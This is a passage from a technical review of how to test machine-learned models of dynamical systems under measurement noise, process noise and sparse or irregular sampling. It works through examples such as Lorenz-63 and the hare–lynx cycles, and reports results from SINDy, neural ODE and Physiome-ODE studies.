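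But averaging doesn't remove the extra σ² in a squared term, since every measurement in the window has the same bias. The integral also blurs any real motion that is faster than the window. Fung therefore describes the weak form as a filter that works well when the measurements are much more frequent than the system's own fluctuations. The error from this blurring may explain why, in *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025), a weak form of SINDy that combines many fits had an error on a damped oscillator that was high even at low noise but didn't grow as the noise increased.

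Fung's own method estimates the clean states and the equations together. Its loss penalises estimated states that differ from the measurements or violate the equations. The method must allow small violations when the system is chaotic. When Fung forced a Lorenz-63 trajectory to obey the equations exactly, tiny numerical errors grew until it left the data after about 7 time units, even though the equations had the correct form and Fung had optimised the parameters and the starting state.

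### Noisy inputs at test time

The same growth limits any forecast that starts from a noisy measurement. If λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, a starting error δ reaches a tolerance ε at

T = ln(ε/δ)/λ

With λ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, a starting error of 0.001 allows 7.7 time units of prediction, and an error of 0.1 allows 2.6. The larger error shortens even a perfect model's prediction by 5.1 time units, so the tester has to subtract this loss before blaming the learned model for a shorter prediction.

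Suppose errors grow as e^(0.9t), a forecast fails when its error reaches 1, and a learned model's forecasts last 5 time units from clean starting states. The model's own errors then have the same effect as a starting error of e^(−0.9 × 5) = 0.011. If the measurements add an independent error of 0.1, the combined starting error is √(0.1² + 0.011²) = 0.1006, and forecasts should last 2.55 time units. A drop from 5 units to about 2.5 is therefore no evidence that the model handles noise badly. If the forecasts last only 1.5 units, about one unit of the loss is due to the model.

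The formula assumes an average growth rate, so comparing each forecast with the true-equations baseline is more reliable.

Noise may cause extra loss by moving the starting state off the attractor. The true Lorenz-63 system returns to it almost immediately because its negative Lyapunov exponent is about −14.5. Several of Park and colleagues' networks had a very inaccurate value for this exponent, so they might respond to a noisy start in ways that clean tests would not reveal. In systems that settle to a resting point, starting errors usually die out, except near a basin boundary.

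### Random disturbances and jumps between basins

Process noise turns the differential equation into a stochastic one:

dx = f(x) dt + s dW

Here dW is a fresh random disturbance at every moment, with variance dt, and s sets its strength. The same starting state now leads to many possible futures, so the forecast should be a distribution. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiskO*, give a simple example with f(x) = −ax. From a known start x₀, the state at time t has a Gaussian distribution with

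mean = x₀e^(−at)

variance = (s²/2a)(1 − e^(−2at))

With a = 1, s = 0.5 and x₀ = 2, the mean after one time unit is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Always forecasting the mean gives half the expected squared error of a single run of the true equations, as with long chaotic forecasts. Comparing one simulated path with one recorded path therefore penalises a correct model.

When the true system is simulated, the tester can draw 1,000 runs each from the model and the system and compare the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance. A real recording contains only one future for each starting state, so the tester can instead check, over many starting states, whether the model's 90% prediction intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time.

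Ma and colleagues point out that different stochastic processes can produce the same distribution at every moment. The tester should therefore also compare pairs of values from the same run, for example through the correlation between the state at one time and one time unit later.

A forecast for a deterministic system can also be a distribution, whose spread expresses uncertainty about the equations. *Distributional Gradient Matching for Learning Uncertain Neural Dynamics Models* (Treven, Wenk and colleagues, 2021) predicts distributions of this kind. More training data should reduce their spread, but it can't reduce the spread caused by process noise.

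If a system has several attractors, process noise can also move it from one basin to another. For example, if the ball between two valleys receives random kicks of strength s to its velocity, it wanders around one resting point and occasionally crosses the hump. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for such escapes, gives an average wait of about 5.7 × e^(2.5/s²) time units, where 2.5 is the energy needed to climb the hump. The wait is about 125,000 time units for s² = 0.25 but only about 840 for s² = 0.5.

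At the lower noise, a recording of 1,000 time units has less than a 1% chance of containing a jump. A model trained on it has the unseen-basin problem, even if the deployed system will eventually cross the hump. A model with the right forces but 10% too much noise variance would jump about 2.5 times as often as the real system.

No model can forecast the moment of a jump far in advance, so the tester should score the average wait between jumps and the share of time spent in each valley. Measuring the average wait with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 jumps. The average forecast position is a poor summary because, when the ball starts near the top of the hump, it may be close to zero even though almost every run soon ends up near one of the two resting points.

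Process noise can also make a system easier to identify because, as the two-variable example showed, independent disturbances push the state off its usual path and reveal how each variable responds. In their work on stochastic systems, Chen and colleagues cite a stronger result by Hansen and Sokol, who found conditions under which recordings made without interventions determine the distribution of outcomes after an intervention.

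The fitting method has to allow for the disturbances, though. *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* explains why the standard weak form gives biased estimates when disturbances are present. They don't vanish from the integral, and those early in a window change the states later in it, so the inputs aren't independent of the errors.

To tell measurement noise from process noise in a recording, a tester can compare measurements a short time τ apart. Independent measurement noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the variance of their difference, however small τ is. Process noise of strength s acting directly on the variable adds about s²τ, which goes to zero as τ shrinks.

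### Choosing and adding the noise

The amount of noise has to depend on the variable, because noise of 0.1 may be trivial for one variable and overwhelming for another. In *Neural Dynamical Systems*, Mehta, Char and colleagues (2020) simulate 100 trajectories, compute each variable's root mean square (RMS), and multiply it by a relative noise level r to set that variable's noise.

Mehta and colleagues describe r times the variable's RMS as the variance of the noise, but it should be the standard deviation, because variance has squared units. With their definition and r = 0.1, a variable with an RMS of 100 would get noise of about 3% of its size, but one with an RMS of 0.01 would get noise about three times its size. Multiplying r by the variable's standard deviation is also better than multiplying it by the RMS, which includes the average level. In Lorenz-63, z has an RMS of about 25 but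 a standard deviation of 8.6, so noise of 10% of the RMS is 29% of the standard deviation.

Published noise levels are hard to compare for the same reason. Fung scales the noise to the standard deviation of the pooled values of all the variables. *Fourier Weak SINDy* (Chen, Fasel and Bizyaeva, 2026) uses the RMS of the pooled values. In Lorenz-63, "10% noise" is about 18% of the standard deviation of x by Fung's definition and 20% by the RMS definition.

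The full procedure is:

1. Simulate clean trajectories and keep them for scoring.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of r times the variable's own, for r = 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Apply it to the training data alone, to the test inputs alone, and then to both.
3. At one middle level, repeat the test with other kinds of noise of the same standard deviation.
4. Score every forecast against the clean trajectory. Against noisy measurements, even a perfect forecast has a mean squared error of σ², which makes good models look more alike than they are.
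5. Plot the error against r on logarithmic axes, with the true equations' error from the same inputs on the same plot.

Plotting error against noise level helps to explain the error. At low noise, doubling the noise quadruples the bias from coefficient shrinkage but only doubles ordinary random error. If the curve is flat at the lowest noise levels, that remaining error is what the method makes even on clean data.

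The third step matters because Fung, Li and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use independent Gaussian noise, which favours methods that average over many measurements. A drifting sensor makes similar errors at successive times. The tester can imitate this by making each error 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, scaled to keep the standard deviation constant. Averaging 50 of these errors is only about as effective as averaging three independent ones, so weak-form fitting should lose much of its advantage. Replacing 1% of the measurements with gross errors tests sensitivity to outliers. Errors shared by several instruments are also worth including because they can create false links between variables.

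Noise can also vary with the state. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) simulated this in five systems, with 25 repeats for each, and compared ways of weighting the data in weak-form fitting. Treating all the data as equally reliable generally gave the largest coefficient errors and the least consistent choice of terms.

Adding noise to population data can produce negative counts, but raising these to zero would make the errors positive on average. *Learning effective models from network dynamics data with multiple initial conditions* (2026) leaves its noisy training values untruncated to keep the noise purely additive.

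### Neural ODEs with three losses

Li and colleagues trained neural ODEs on 10,000 noisy measurements of Lorenz-63 with three different losses. The trajectory loss starts the solver at a noisy measurement and compares its path with the next 24 measurements. The weak-form loss needs no solver, and the combined loss adds one-step forecasts to the weak-form loss. The table also includes DeepSkip, which fits random features by linear regression, and RAFDA, which uses a Kalman filter to estimate the clean states during training. The first five columns of numbers give valid prediction times in Lyapunov times, averaged over 30 starts. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's long-run distribution matches the true one.

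| Method | 0% noise | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | KL divergence at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, trajectory loss | 2.55 | 1.88 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 6.82 |
| Neural ODE, weak-form loss | 3.19 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Neural ODE, combined loss | 2.70 | 2.77 | 2.90 | 2.23 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| DeepSkip | 4.47 | 1.54 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 18.82 |
| RAFDA | 1.51 | 3.13 | 2.62 | 1.91 | 1.16 | 0.06 |

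Of these five methods, DeepSkip had the longest forecasts on clean data and the shortest at 5% noise and above. The reservoir computer in the Common Task Framework had a similar weakness. Choosing a method for noisy data by its score on clean data would therefore be a mistake.

The table almost certainly shows the effect of noise in the training data alone. If the starting states had also been noisy, 20% noise would have given them an error of about 0.38, above the tolerance of 0.3, and most forecasts would have failed immediately.

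Li and colleagues report that at 20% noise the combined loss extends the forecast by 26% over the weak-form loss. The difference is 0.20 Lyapunov times, only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 0.15 if the two sets of forecasts are independent. The two losses differ more clearly in their long-run distributions.

The weak form alone was less reliable on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Its forecasts on clean data stayed accurate slightly longer than those of the other neural ODEs, but its KL divergence was at least 1.57 at every noise level, including zero. The combined loss had a KL divergence of 0.93 on clean data and 0.008 at 5% noise, so error doesn't always rise with noise, and a test at only two noise levels could miss this. Li and colleagues suggest that moderate noise kept the network from fitting small errors in the numerical integrals.

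### Library-based models and pretrained forecasters

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary SINDy, weak SINDy and their version of weak SINDy, which uses sine waves as test functions and picks the frequencies at which the data vary most. On Lorenz-63, their version selected exactly the right terms in every run with up to 25% noise. At 100% noise, its median relative coefficient error was around 0.1, compared with around 10 for ordinary SINDy. They also simulated 200 learned models from each method, with noise of up to 30%. Ordinary SINDy and weak SINDy each produced 12 unstable models, and their version produced none.

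Several choices made the task easier. The recordings had 1,000 measurements per time unit, ten times as many as Li and colleagues used, so integration averaged over far more errors. The new method's sparsity threshold was 0.5, below the smallest nonzero coefficient in any of the four test systems, which is 1. Chen and colleagues also compared their method only with standard versions of SINDy and weak SINDy, leaving for later work comparisons with versions that adapt their settings to the data.

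A model can also have a low coefficient error despite missing terms. In Lorenz-63, one coefficient is 28, while three have a size of 1. Deleting those three terms gives a relative error of only 0.055. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the number of correct terms divided by the total of correct, false and missing terms. A model with all seven true terms and three false ones would score 0.7. At 100% noise, the median score was about 0.7 for their method and about 0.2 for ordinary SINDy.

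Fung's method reliably recovered the right terms of Lorenz-63 with up to 30% noise and outperformed three other methods on this system and two others. Fung didn't search all the competing methods' settings, but he gave one of them ten times as many measurements and two a smaller library on Lorenz-63.

Building known equations into a model doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. The models of Mehta and colleagues use neural networks to estimate the parameters of known equations and to add corrections. At high noise, their accuracy fell faster than that of the other models, relative to each model's score on clean data, but they still made the smallest errors. They would have ranked poorly on relative loss of accuracy alone.

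None of these comparisons includes a pretrained forecaster. *Panda* (Lai and Bao, 2025) describes one that was trained on 20,000 simulated chaotic systems and can forecast real experimental recordings. These recordings contain noise, but testing on them can't separate the effect of noise from the effects of other differences between the recordings and the simulations.

For a controlled test, one can add noise with standard deviation σ to the context of a simulated system and leave the pretrained model unchanged. The copying baseline should receive the same noisy context. It copies the measurement errors along with the values, so its root-mean-square error against the clean trajectory will usually be at least σ, even when it finds a perfect match. A forecaster with an error well below σ must have filtered out some of the noise.

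## Testing under sparse and irregular sampling

Even exact measurements can mislead a model if they come too rarely or at the wrong times. "Irregular sampling" covers four different changes:

| Change | Example | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer samples | Someone counts hares and lynx every two years instead of every year | Keep every second measurement |
| Uneven times | The counts depend on the weather | Draw random gaps with the same average length |
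| Variables measured at different times | Hares are counted in spring, lynx in autumn | Give each variable its own schedule |
| Times that depend on the state | Rangers count more often when lynx are scarce | Let the chance of a measurement depend on the state |

Researchers usually create sparse, irregular data by deleting values at random. This thins the recording, makes the gaps between measurements uneven and leaves different variables measured at different times. Because all three changes happen together, a drop in accuracy can't be traced to any one of them.

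### What a long interval does to dependencies

Consider a chain in which x1 drives x2, and x2 drives x3:

x1′ = −x1

x2′ = x1 − x2

x3′ = x2 − x3

The equation for x3 doesn't contain x1, but a map from one measurement to the next also includes indirect effects. With an interval of Δ, the correct map gives x1 a weight of Δe^(−Δ) in predicting x2 and (Δ²/2)e^(−Δ) in predicting x3. The apparent direct link from x1 to x3 is therefore Δ/2 times as strong as the true link from x1 to x2, or 5% as strong at an interval of 0.1, 100% at 2 and 200% at 4. A threshold could remove only the false link at an interval of 0.1, but at 2 any threshold that removes the false link also removes the true one.

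More data at the same interval would not help, because the map already forecasts correctly. A linear model that integrates a vector field between measurements can do better, because for this chain the exact map at any single interval determines the equations, including the absence of x1 from the equation for x3.

Oscillating systems don't always have this property. Small loops in the hare and lynx system take about 8.9 years. Between counts taken eight years apart, the populations move forward nine tenths of a loop, which looks the same as moving back one tenth. The counts therefore also fit a cycle of about 80 years in which the lynx increase before the hares. Sampling at uneven intervals can help. A few five-year gaps would distinguish the two cycles, because in five years the true cycle advances by 56% of a loop and the false one goes back by 6%.

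Variables measured at different times can also seem to change in the wrong order. Suppose x2 repeats x1 with a delay of 0.3 time units, but x2 is always measured 0.5 units after x1. If a spreadsheet puts each pair of measurements in one row with a single time, x2 will seem to lead x1 by 0.2 units. The data need a separate time for every value to preserve the correct order.

Thinning a recording both lengthens the interval between measurements and reduces their number. If keeping only every tenth measurement harms the model, the tester can separate these effects by training another model on ten times as many trajectories, thinned in the same way. If accuracy recovers, the first model lacked data; otherwise, the interval itself is probably too long. For example, with x′ = −x and a gap of five time units, only 0.7% of each value is left at the next measurement, so measurement noise of 1% would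 hide it.

### Models that work at only one step size

A neural ODE is meant to represent continuous time, but its solver can also tie it to the sampling interval of its training data. Euler's method, the simplest solver, multiplies the rate of change by the step size and adds the result to the state.

Suppose the data come from x′ = −x, measured every 0.5 time units, and the model has the form x′ = ax with one Euler step per interval. Each true value is e^(−0.5) = 0.607 times the one before, so training sets 1 + 0.5a to 0.607, which gives a = −0.787. The model is exact at the training interval, although its decay rate is 21% too low. If the user takes steps of 0.1 instead, starting from 1, the model predicts 0.664 at t = 0.5, where the true value is 0.607.

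The table shows the prediction at t = 0.5 for several step sizes. The last column uses a rate of −1.0008, learned with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which evaluates the rate of change four times per step.

| Step size | True rate, Euler steps | Rate learned with Euler steps | Rate learned with RK4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.645 | 0.606 |
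| 0.1 | 0.590 | 0.664 | 0.606 |
| 0.01 | 0.605 | 0.674 | 0.606 |

Smaller steps bring the true equation closer to the right answer, 0.607, but take the model trained with Euler steps further away from it. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, turned this difference into a test:

1. Train the model on data with an interval of Δt.
2. Run it on a held-out trajectory with many step sizes h, both larger and smaller than Δt.
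3. Plot the error against h. As h shrinks, the error should level off at about its value for h = Δt, or below it. A sharp dip at h = Δt means that the model works only at that step.

Every network trained with Euler steps failed the test, and every network of the same design trained with RK4 steps passed. The training systems were the predator–prey equations, a rotating fluid flow and a pendulum in two sets of coordinates.

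Their simplest example, a frictionless spring with x′ = y and y′ = −x, shows how a failure can create a spurious dependency. They measured the spring every 0.1 time units and trained a linear model using one Euler step per interval. The equations that fit these data exactly are x′ = −0.05x + 0.998y and y′ = −0.998x − 0.05y. The extra terms, −0.05x and −0.05y, act as friction. They cancel the Euler error at a step of 0.1, but when the learned equations are solved with very small steps, the swings shrink by 27% per cycle.

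SINDy has the same weakness. Estimating a rate from the difference between the current measurement and the next is equivalent to taking one Euler step. SINDy models fitted this way failed the test, while those fitted with a five-point formula passed.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues also trained on pendulum data with a basic sampling interval of 0.05, made uneven by timing errors and skipped measurements. Although the solver received the true gaps between measurements, the Euler-trained network still failed, and its error was lowest near the average gap. Supplying the correct times therefore isn't enough if the solver is too crude.

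Another experiment started the pendulum from new states and used steps of 0.001, a hundredth of the training interval. The Euler-trained network's predictions soon diverged from the true trajectories. This experiment changed both the starting state and the step size, and the network might have done much better at the training interval. A level 2 test should keep the step size fixed.

A model can pass the solver-step test with the wrong equations. The swapped two-variable model from earlier would pass on the trajectory from (1, 1), because it has a valid vector field, even though it is the wrong one. Krishnapriyan and colleagues claim only that a passing model has learned some continuous system. They excluded chaotic systems and systems that need extremely small steps, and they left solvers that choose their own steps for later work, though a tester can check these similarly by tightening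 their error tolerance.

### Recovering a graph from uneven measurements

The choice of solver also affects which links a method finds. *Causal Structure Learning for Dynamical Systems with Theoretical Score Analysis*, by Tagliapietra, Ensinger and colleagues, introduces CADYT, which learns a vector field and a causal graph together. It fits each variable's rate of change with a Gaussian process, a flexible form of regression, and uses the actual gaps between measurements. It adds a link only if doing so shortens the combined description of the model and its remaining errors.

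CADYT was compared with PCMCI+, DYNOTEARS and VARLiNGAM, three methods that assume evenly spaced samples, on random systems of 5, 10 and 15 variables. Every method did slightly worse on irregularly sampled data, and CADYT's graphs stayed closest to the true ones. On ten systems of four unconnected variables, CADYT found no links, while VARLiNGAM found false links in 30% of cases, PCMCI+ in 60% and DYNOTEARS in all.

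CADYT can use solvers of different orders, the lowest being Euler's method. Higher-order solvers generally gave better graphs on irregular data. When the systems contained feedback loops, the Euler version got worse while the others held steady or improved. This may be because a rate learned with one Euler step per interval contains the same false link as the map does, which in the chain is the link from x1 to x3.

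The method assumes that every relevant variable is recorded and that the longest gap between samples is shorter than half the period of the fastest oscillation. For small hare and lynx population cycles, the gap must be less than 4.4 years. Tagliapietra and colleagues also warn that the underlying regression is sensitive to high noise. Their tests on a real pair of spring-connected masses and on a chaotic oscillator used only regular sampling, to be fair to the other methods.

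### How models represent uneven times

Most real recordings are incomplete, so even a neural ODE, which can make predictions for any time, has to estimate the state from scattered measurements.

A latent ODE represents the system with a hidden state z. An encoder uses all the measurements in the context to estimate z at the starting time. A solver then runs z forward by a learned differential equation, and a decoder converts z into a prediction at any time. The encoder is often an ODE-RNN, which Lagemann and colleagues describe as a recurrent network that updates at each measurement and uses a neural ODE to evolve its hidden state in between. In a standard latent ODE, the starting state determines everything that follows, so the model can't represent a random disturbance halfway through a trajectory except by changing its estimate of the starting state.

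A neural controlled differential equation lets the measurements steer the hidden state throughout. The modeller draws a smooth curve X(t) through them, with time itself as one of its components, and the hidden state follows

dz/dt = f(z) dX/dt

where f(z) is a matrix computed by a neural network. This assumes that the curve is close to the truth between measurements. A curve through hare counts taken every eight years would miss most of each cycle. It can also leak the future, because many smoothing methods use the next measurement to decide how the curve should approach it. In a forecasting test, the curve has to depend only on measurements the model would already have.

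The simplest option is to give an ordinary network the time gap as an extra input:

x(t + Δ) = F(x(t), Δ)

This works only if the gaps in training are varied enough. If every training gap is 0.5, the training data don't show the network how the state changes over a different gap. The tester can compare one jump of 0.5 with five jumps of 0.1, since there is no solver step to refine. For a deterministic system with a fully observed state, the two predictions should agree.

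Lagemann and colleagues' model also avoids a solver. It takes the requested time as an input and directly computes the latent state at that time. Its errors were very similar on regular and irregular schedules for both a pendulum and a chemical reaction that spreads through space.

### Changing and swapping schedules

A good score with one irregular schedule doesn't show whether the model has learned the system or become used to that schedule. The following test separates the two:

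1. Simulate each trajectory once, in steps much finer than the shortest gap, and store it.
2. Read off measurements from the stored trajectory on three schedules: evenly spaced, slightly jittered and completely random. Use the same number of measurements each time.
3. Train a separate model on each schedule, and test each model on all three. This gives nine combinations.
4. Score every forecast against the stored trajectory at the same closely spaced times.

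Keeping the number of measurements equal separates the effect of uneven timing from the effect of having fewer samples, but it doesn't make the schedules equally informative. In the completely random (Poisson) schedule, 5% of the gaps are more than three times the average. Because long gaps cover more time, a randomly chosen moment falls in a gap that is, on average, twice the mean length. Forecasts from the true equations may therefore also be worse with irregular measurements, so this baseline has to use the same measurements as the model.

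If a model trained on evenly spaced samples fails on randomly timed ones, but a model trained on randomly timed samples succeeds on both, the first model depends on its training schedule. If all the models fail on randomly timed samples but the true equations do not, the problem is probably the method itself.

An early experiment shows why the swap is necessary. Mehta and colleagues simulated the Lorenz system and a projectile, sampled them every 0.5 seconds on average, and shifted each measurement time by up to 0.1 or 0.25 seconds. Their LSTM and ordinary network received the times as inputs. The table shows how much the larger shift changed each method's error, apparently relative to regular sampling.

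| Method | Lorenz | Projectile |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | +1% | +8% |
| LSTM | +3% | +13% |
| Ordinary network | +11% | +13% |
| SINDy | +217% | +34% |
| Known equations with learned parameters and corrections | −7% | −10% |

Mehta and colleagues attribute SINDy's failure to its use of finite differences. They suggest that their own model, in the last row, improved because varied training times helped it generalise. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

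The experiment applied the jitter to both training and test data, so it shows that most of these methods can learn from uneven data, but not how well a model trained on regularly sampled data works on irregularly sampled data. It also kept the number of measurements the same, so it doesn't test sparse data.

### Trajectories that do not depend on when they are observed

The first step of the schedule test, simulating finely before choosing the measurements, is important. *Towards Continuous-time Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm, Wiedemann and Chen, 2026) makes it a formal requirement. The paper takes Thumm and Chen's generator of random systems with interventions, which used evenly spaced steps, and extends it to continuous time. It defines a generator as truly continuous only if it has a single underlying random process whose distribution doesn't depend on the measurement times. The schedule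 then determines only which points of the trajectory are recorded.

A common shortcut breaks this rule. To save computation, a programmer may simulate a stochastic equation with one Euler step per gap between measurements. Take dx = −x dt + dW, starting from x = 1. The table gives the distribution of x at t = 0.5:

| Simulation | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no measurement before 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
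| Five steps, with a measurement every 0.1 | 0.590 | 0.343 |
| Exact process | 0.607 | 0.316 |

Adding four earlier measurements changes the simulated system's likely state at t = 0.5, even though no one has intervened on the system. A model trained on such data can learn a dependence on the measurement schedule that comes from the simulator rather than from the system. If the decay rate times the gap between measurements exceeds 2, the simulated values grow without limit. Simulating in fine steps, whatever the schedule, avoids these problems. This meets the definition only approximately, but the error vanishes as the steps shrink.

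Thumm and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the outcome of an intervention, using data from each kind of simulation. The models trained on finely simulated data did better in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.5% to 4% of the loss. On irregular schedules, the differences grew when the test data were also finely simulated.

Thumm and colleagues note that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance once in 256 times. But the eight comparisons involve only four pairs of trained models, some tested several times, and four wins out of four would happen by chance once in 16 times. Each model was trained only once, and they say the result needs repeating with more seeds.

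They also found that giving the model explicit times made almost no difference after training on finely simulated data. But the test data were evenly spaced, so a measurement's position in the series already gave its time. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can ignore the times when the spacing varies. Under the definition, the trajectory doesn't depend on the sampling schedule, but a forecast must still account for the time gap. For example, a value that decays exponentially at rate 1 keeps 90% of its size over 0.1 time units and 61% over 0.5.

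The first results on real, irregularly timed data are modest. Without refitting, one model's forecasts of concentrations of the blood-thinning drug warfarin had a correlation of 0.88 with patients' measured values, but their root-mean-square error was only 1.8% lower than that of a constant forecast. For the asthma drug theophylline, the model's error was 1.8% higher than that of a constant forecast.

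### Physiome-ODE and the constant baseline

Constant forecasts are hard to beat on the datasets researchers usually use to study irregular sampling. In *Physiome-ODE*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) examined four of these datasets, three from hospitals and one from weather stations. They gave GraFITi, a network that treats measurements as a graph, the same dummy time for every forecast, so it could use past measurements to choose a level but had to predict that level for all later times. On two of the hospital datasets, this version beat all four models based on differential equations. On the third, the best of those models was ahead by less than the variation between runs.

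One explanation is that the hospital records lack information needed for forecasting. Klötergens and colleagues note that nobody can predict a patient's blood glucose without knowing what the patient has eaten. They therefore built a benchmark from published equations, which guarantees that no outside influence is missing. They took 208 biological models, varied the starting states and constants, and kept the 50 whose trajectories changed most unevenly over time and differed most from one another. From each of these models they generated a dataset of 2,000 series. They deleted 80% of the values at random, added slight noise, and tested how well each method could forecast the second half of a series from the first.

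| Method | How it handles time | Average rank | Datasets won or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinODEnet | Linear differential equation in a latent space, corrected at each measurement | 2.10 | 25 |
| GraFITi | Graph network, no differential equation | 2.20 | 10 |
| Continuous recurrent units | Stochastic differential equation, corrected at each measurement | 2.82 | 8 |
| Constant forecast | None | 2.86 | 15 |
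| Neural flows | Learns the solution curves directly | 4.82 | 2 |
| GRU-ODE-Bayes | Continuous recurrent network, corrected at each measurement | 5.90 | 0 |

The constant forecast had almost the same average rank as the third-placed method, and a far better one than two models designed for irregular data. It was best or joint best on nine of the ten datasets with the most varied trajectories, though always by less than the spread between repeats. On three of these datasets, every method had an error close to 1, about what forecasting the average would give. But the constant forecast did very badly on other datasets, including one where its error was 0.742 and LinODEnet's was 0.084. An average rank can treat a lead of 0.004 the same as a ninefold difference in error, so a report should also give the errors themselves.

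Klötergens and colleagues suggest that the hardest datasets are too difficult for current methods. On the Lorenz system too, no method clearly beat the constant forecast once most of the values were removed. But the remaining measurements may also contain too little information for any method to do better, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. Klötergens and colleagues give 0.0025 as the lowest possible error, but this is only the variance of the noise in the values being forecast. A forecaster who knew the equations would still have to estimate the state and their constants from a fifth of the data. Fitting the true equations to the same measurements would give a realistic lower limit on the error.

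The benchmark covers only familiar conditions (level 0), because its training and test series come from the same range of states and constants and have the same kind of gaps. A high rank is therefore not evidence that a method will work with a new sampling schedule.

### When the measurement times carry information

Random deletion also fails to reproduce a problem common in hospitals, where staff measure a patient more often during illness. Suppose a patient is ill 20% of the time, with a symptom score of 30 when ill and 10 when well. The true average is 14. If staff take ten times as many measurements per hour during illness, 71% of the recorded values come from those periods, and the recorded average is 24.3.

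How much irregular sampling harms a forecasting model depends on what triggers each measurement. If nurses use the scores already on the chart to decide when to measure again, a model that uses the whole chart can still learn correctly how the patient's condition changes, although it will see few examples of good health. If patients ring for a nurse when they feel worse, the timing depends on a change that nobody has recorded yet. The data then include the random declines but omit many of the recoveries, so the model will overestimate how often patients deteriorate.

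A model that receives the gaps between measurements as inputs may learn to treat a short gap as a sign of illness, which is a spurious dependency. This improves its forecasts as long as nurses measure sicker patients more often, but it fails in a hospital that measures everyone every four hours. This is the same problem as the link from X to Y in the hidden-driver example, with the measurement schedule in place of X.

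The requested forecast time can also leak information. If the tester asks for a forecast at the next recorded measurement and that is only ten minutes away, the model can use the short gap as a sign that someone was worried about the patient. Testers should therefore fix forecast times in advance. If only irregular data are available, they can at least choose a target such as the first measurement after six hours, though its timing may still depend on the patient.

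In a simulation, the tester can compare a schedule that depends on the state with a random one that has the same number of measurements, and score both on the full stored trajectory. With real records, two checks are possible:

- Keep the measurement times but replace all the values with their average. If a model trained on these data still beats a constant forecast, the times carry information about the patient.
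- Thin the busy periods until no two measurements are closer together than in the quiet periods, then repeat the forecasts with the same model. A large change suggests that the model relies on the schedule, although some loss is normal because it has less data.

A modeller can also extend a latent ODE to predict the measurement times by letting the hidden state determine how likely a measurement is at each moment. The model then uses the information in the timing explicitly, but it also learns one hospital's measurement practices, so it still needs to be tested at a second hospital.

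A hospital measurement can change the patient's trajectory, because a doctor who sees a high score will treat the patient. The trajectory then depends on when the measurement is taken, and the criterion of Thumm and colleagues fails unless the model includes the treatment. A simulation of such patients must include the doctor's treatment rule as well as the equations for the illness, and changing the measurement schedule becomes an intervention (level 5).
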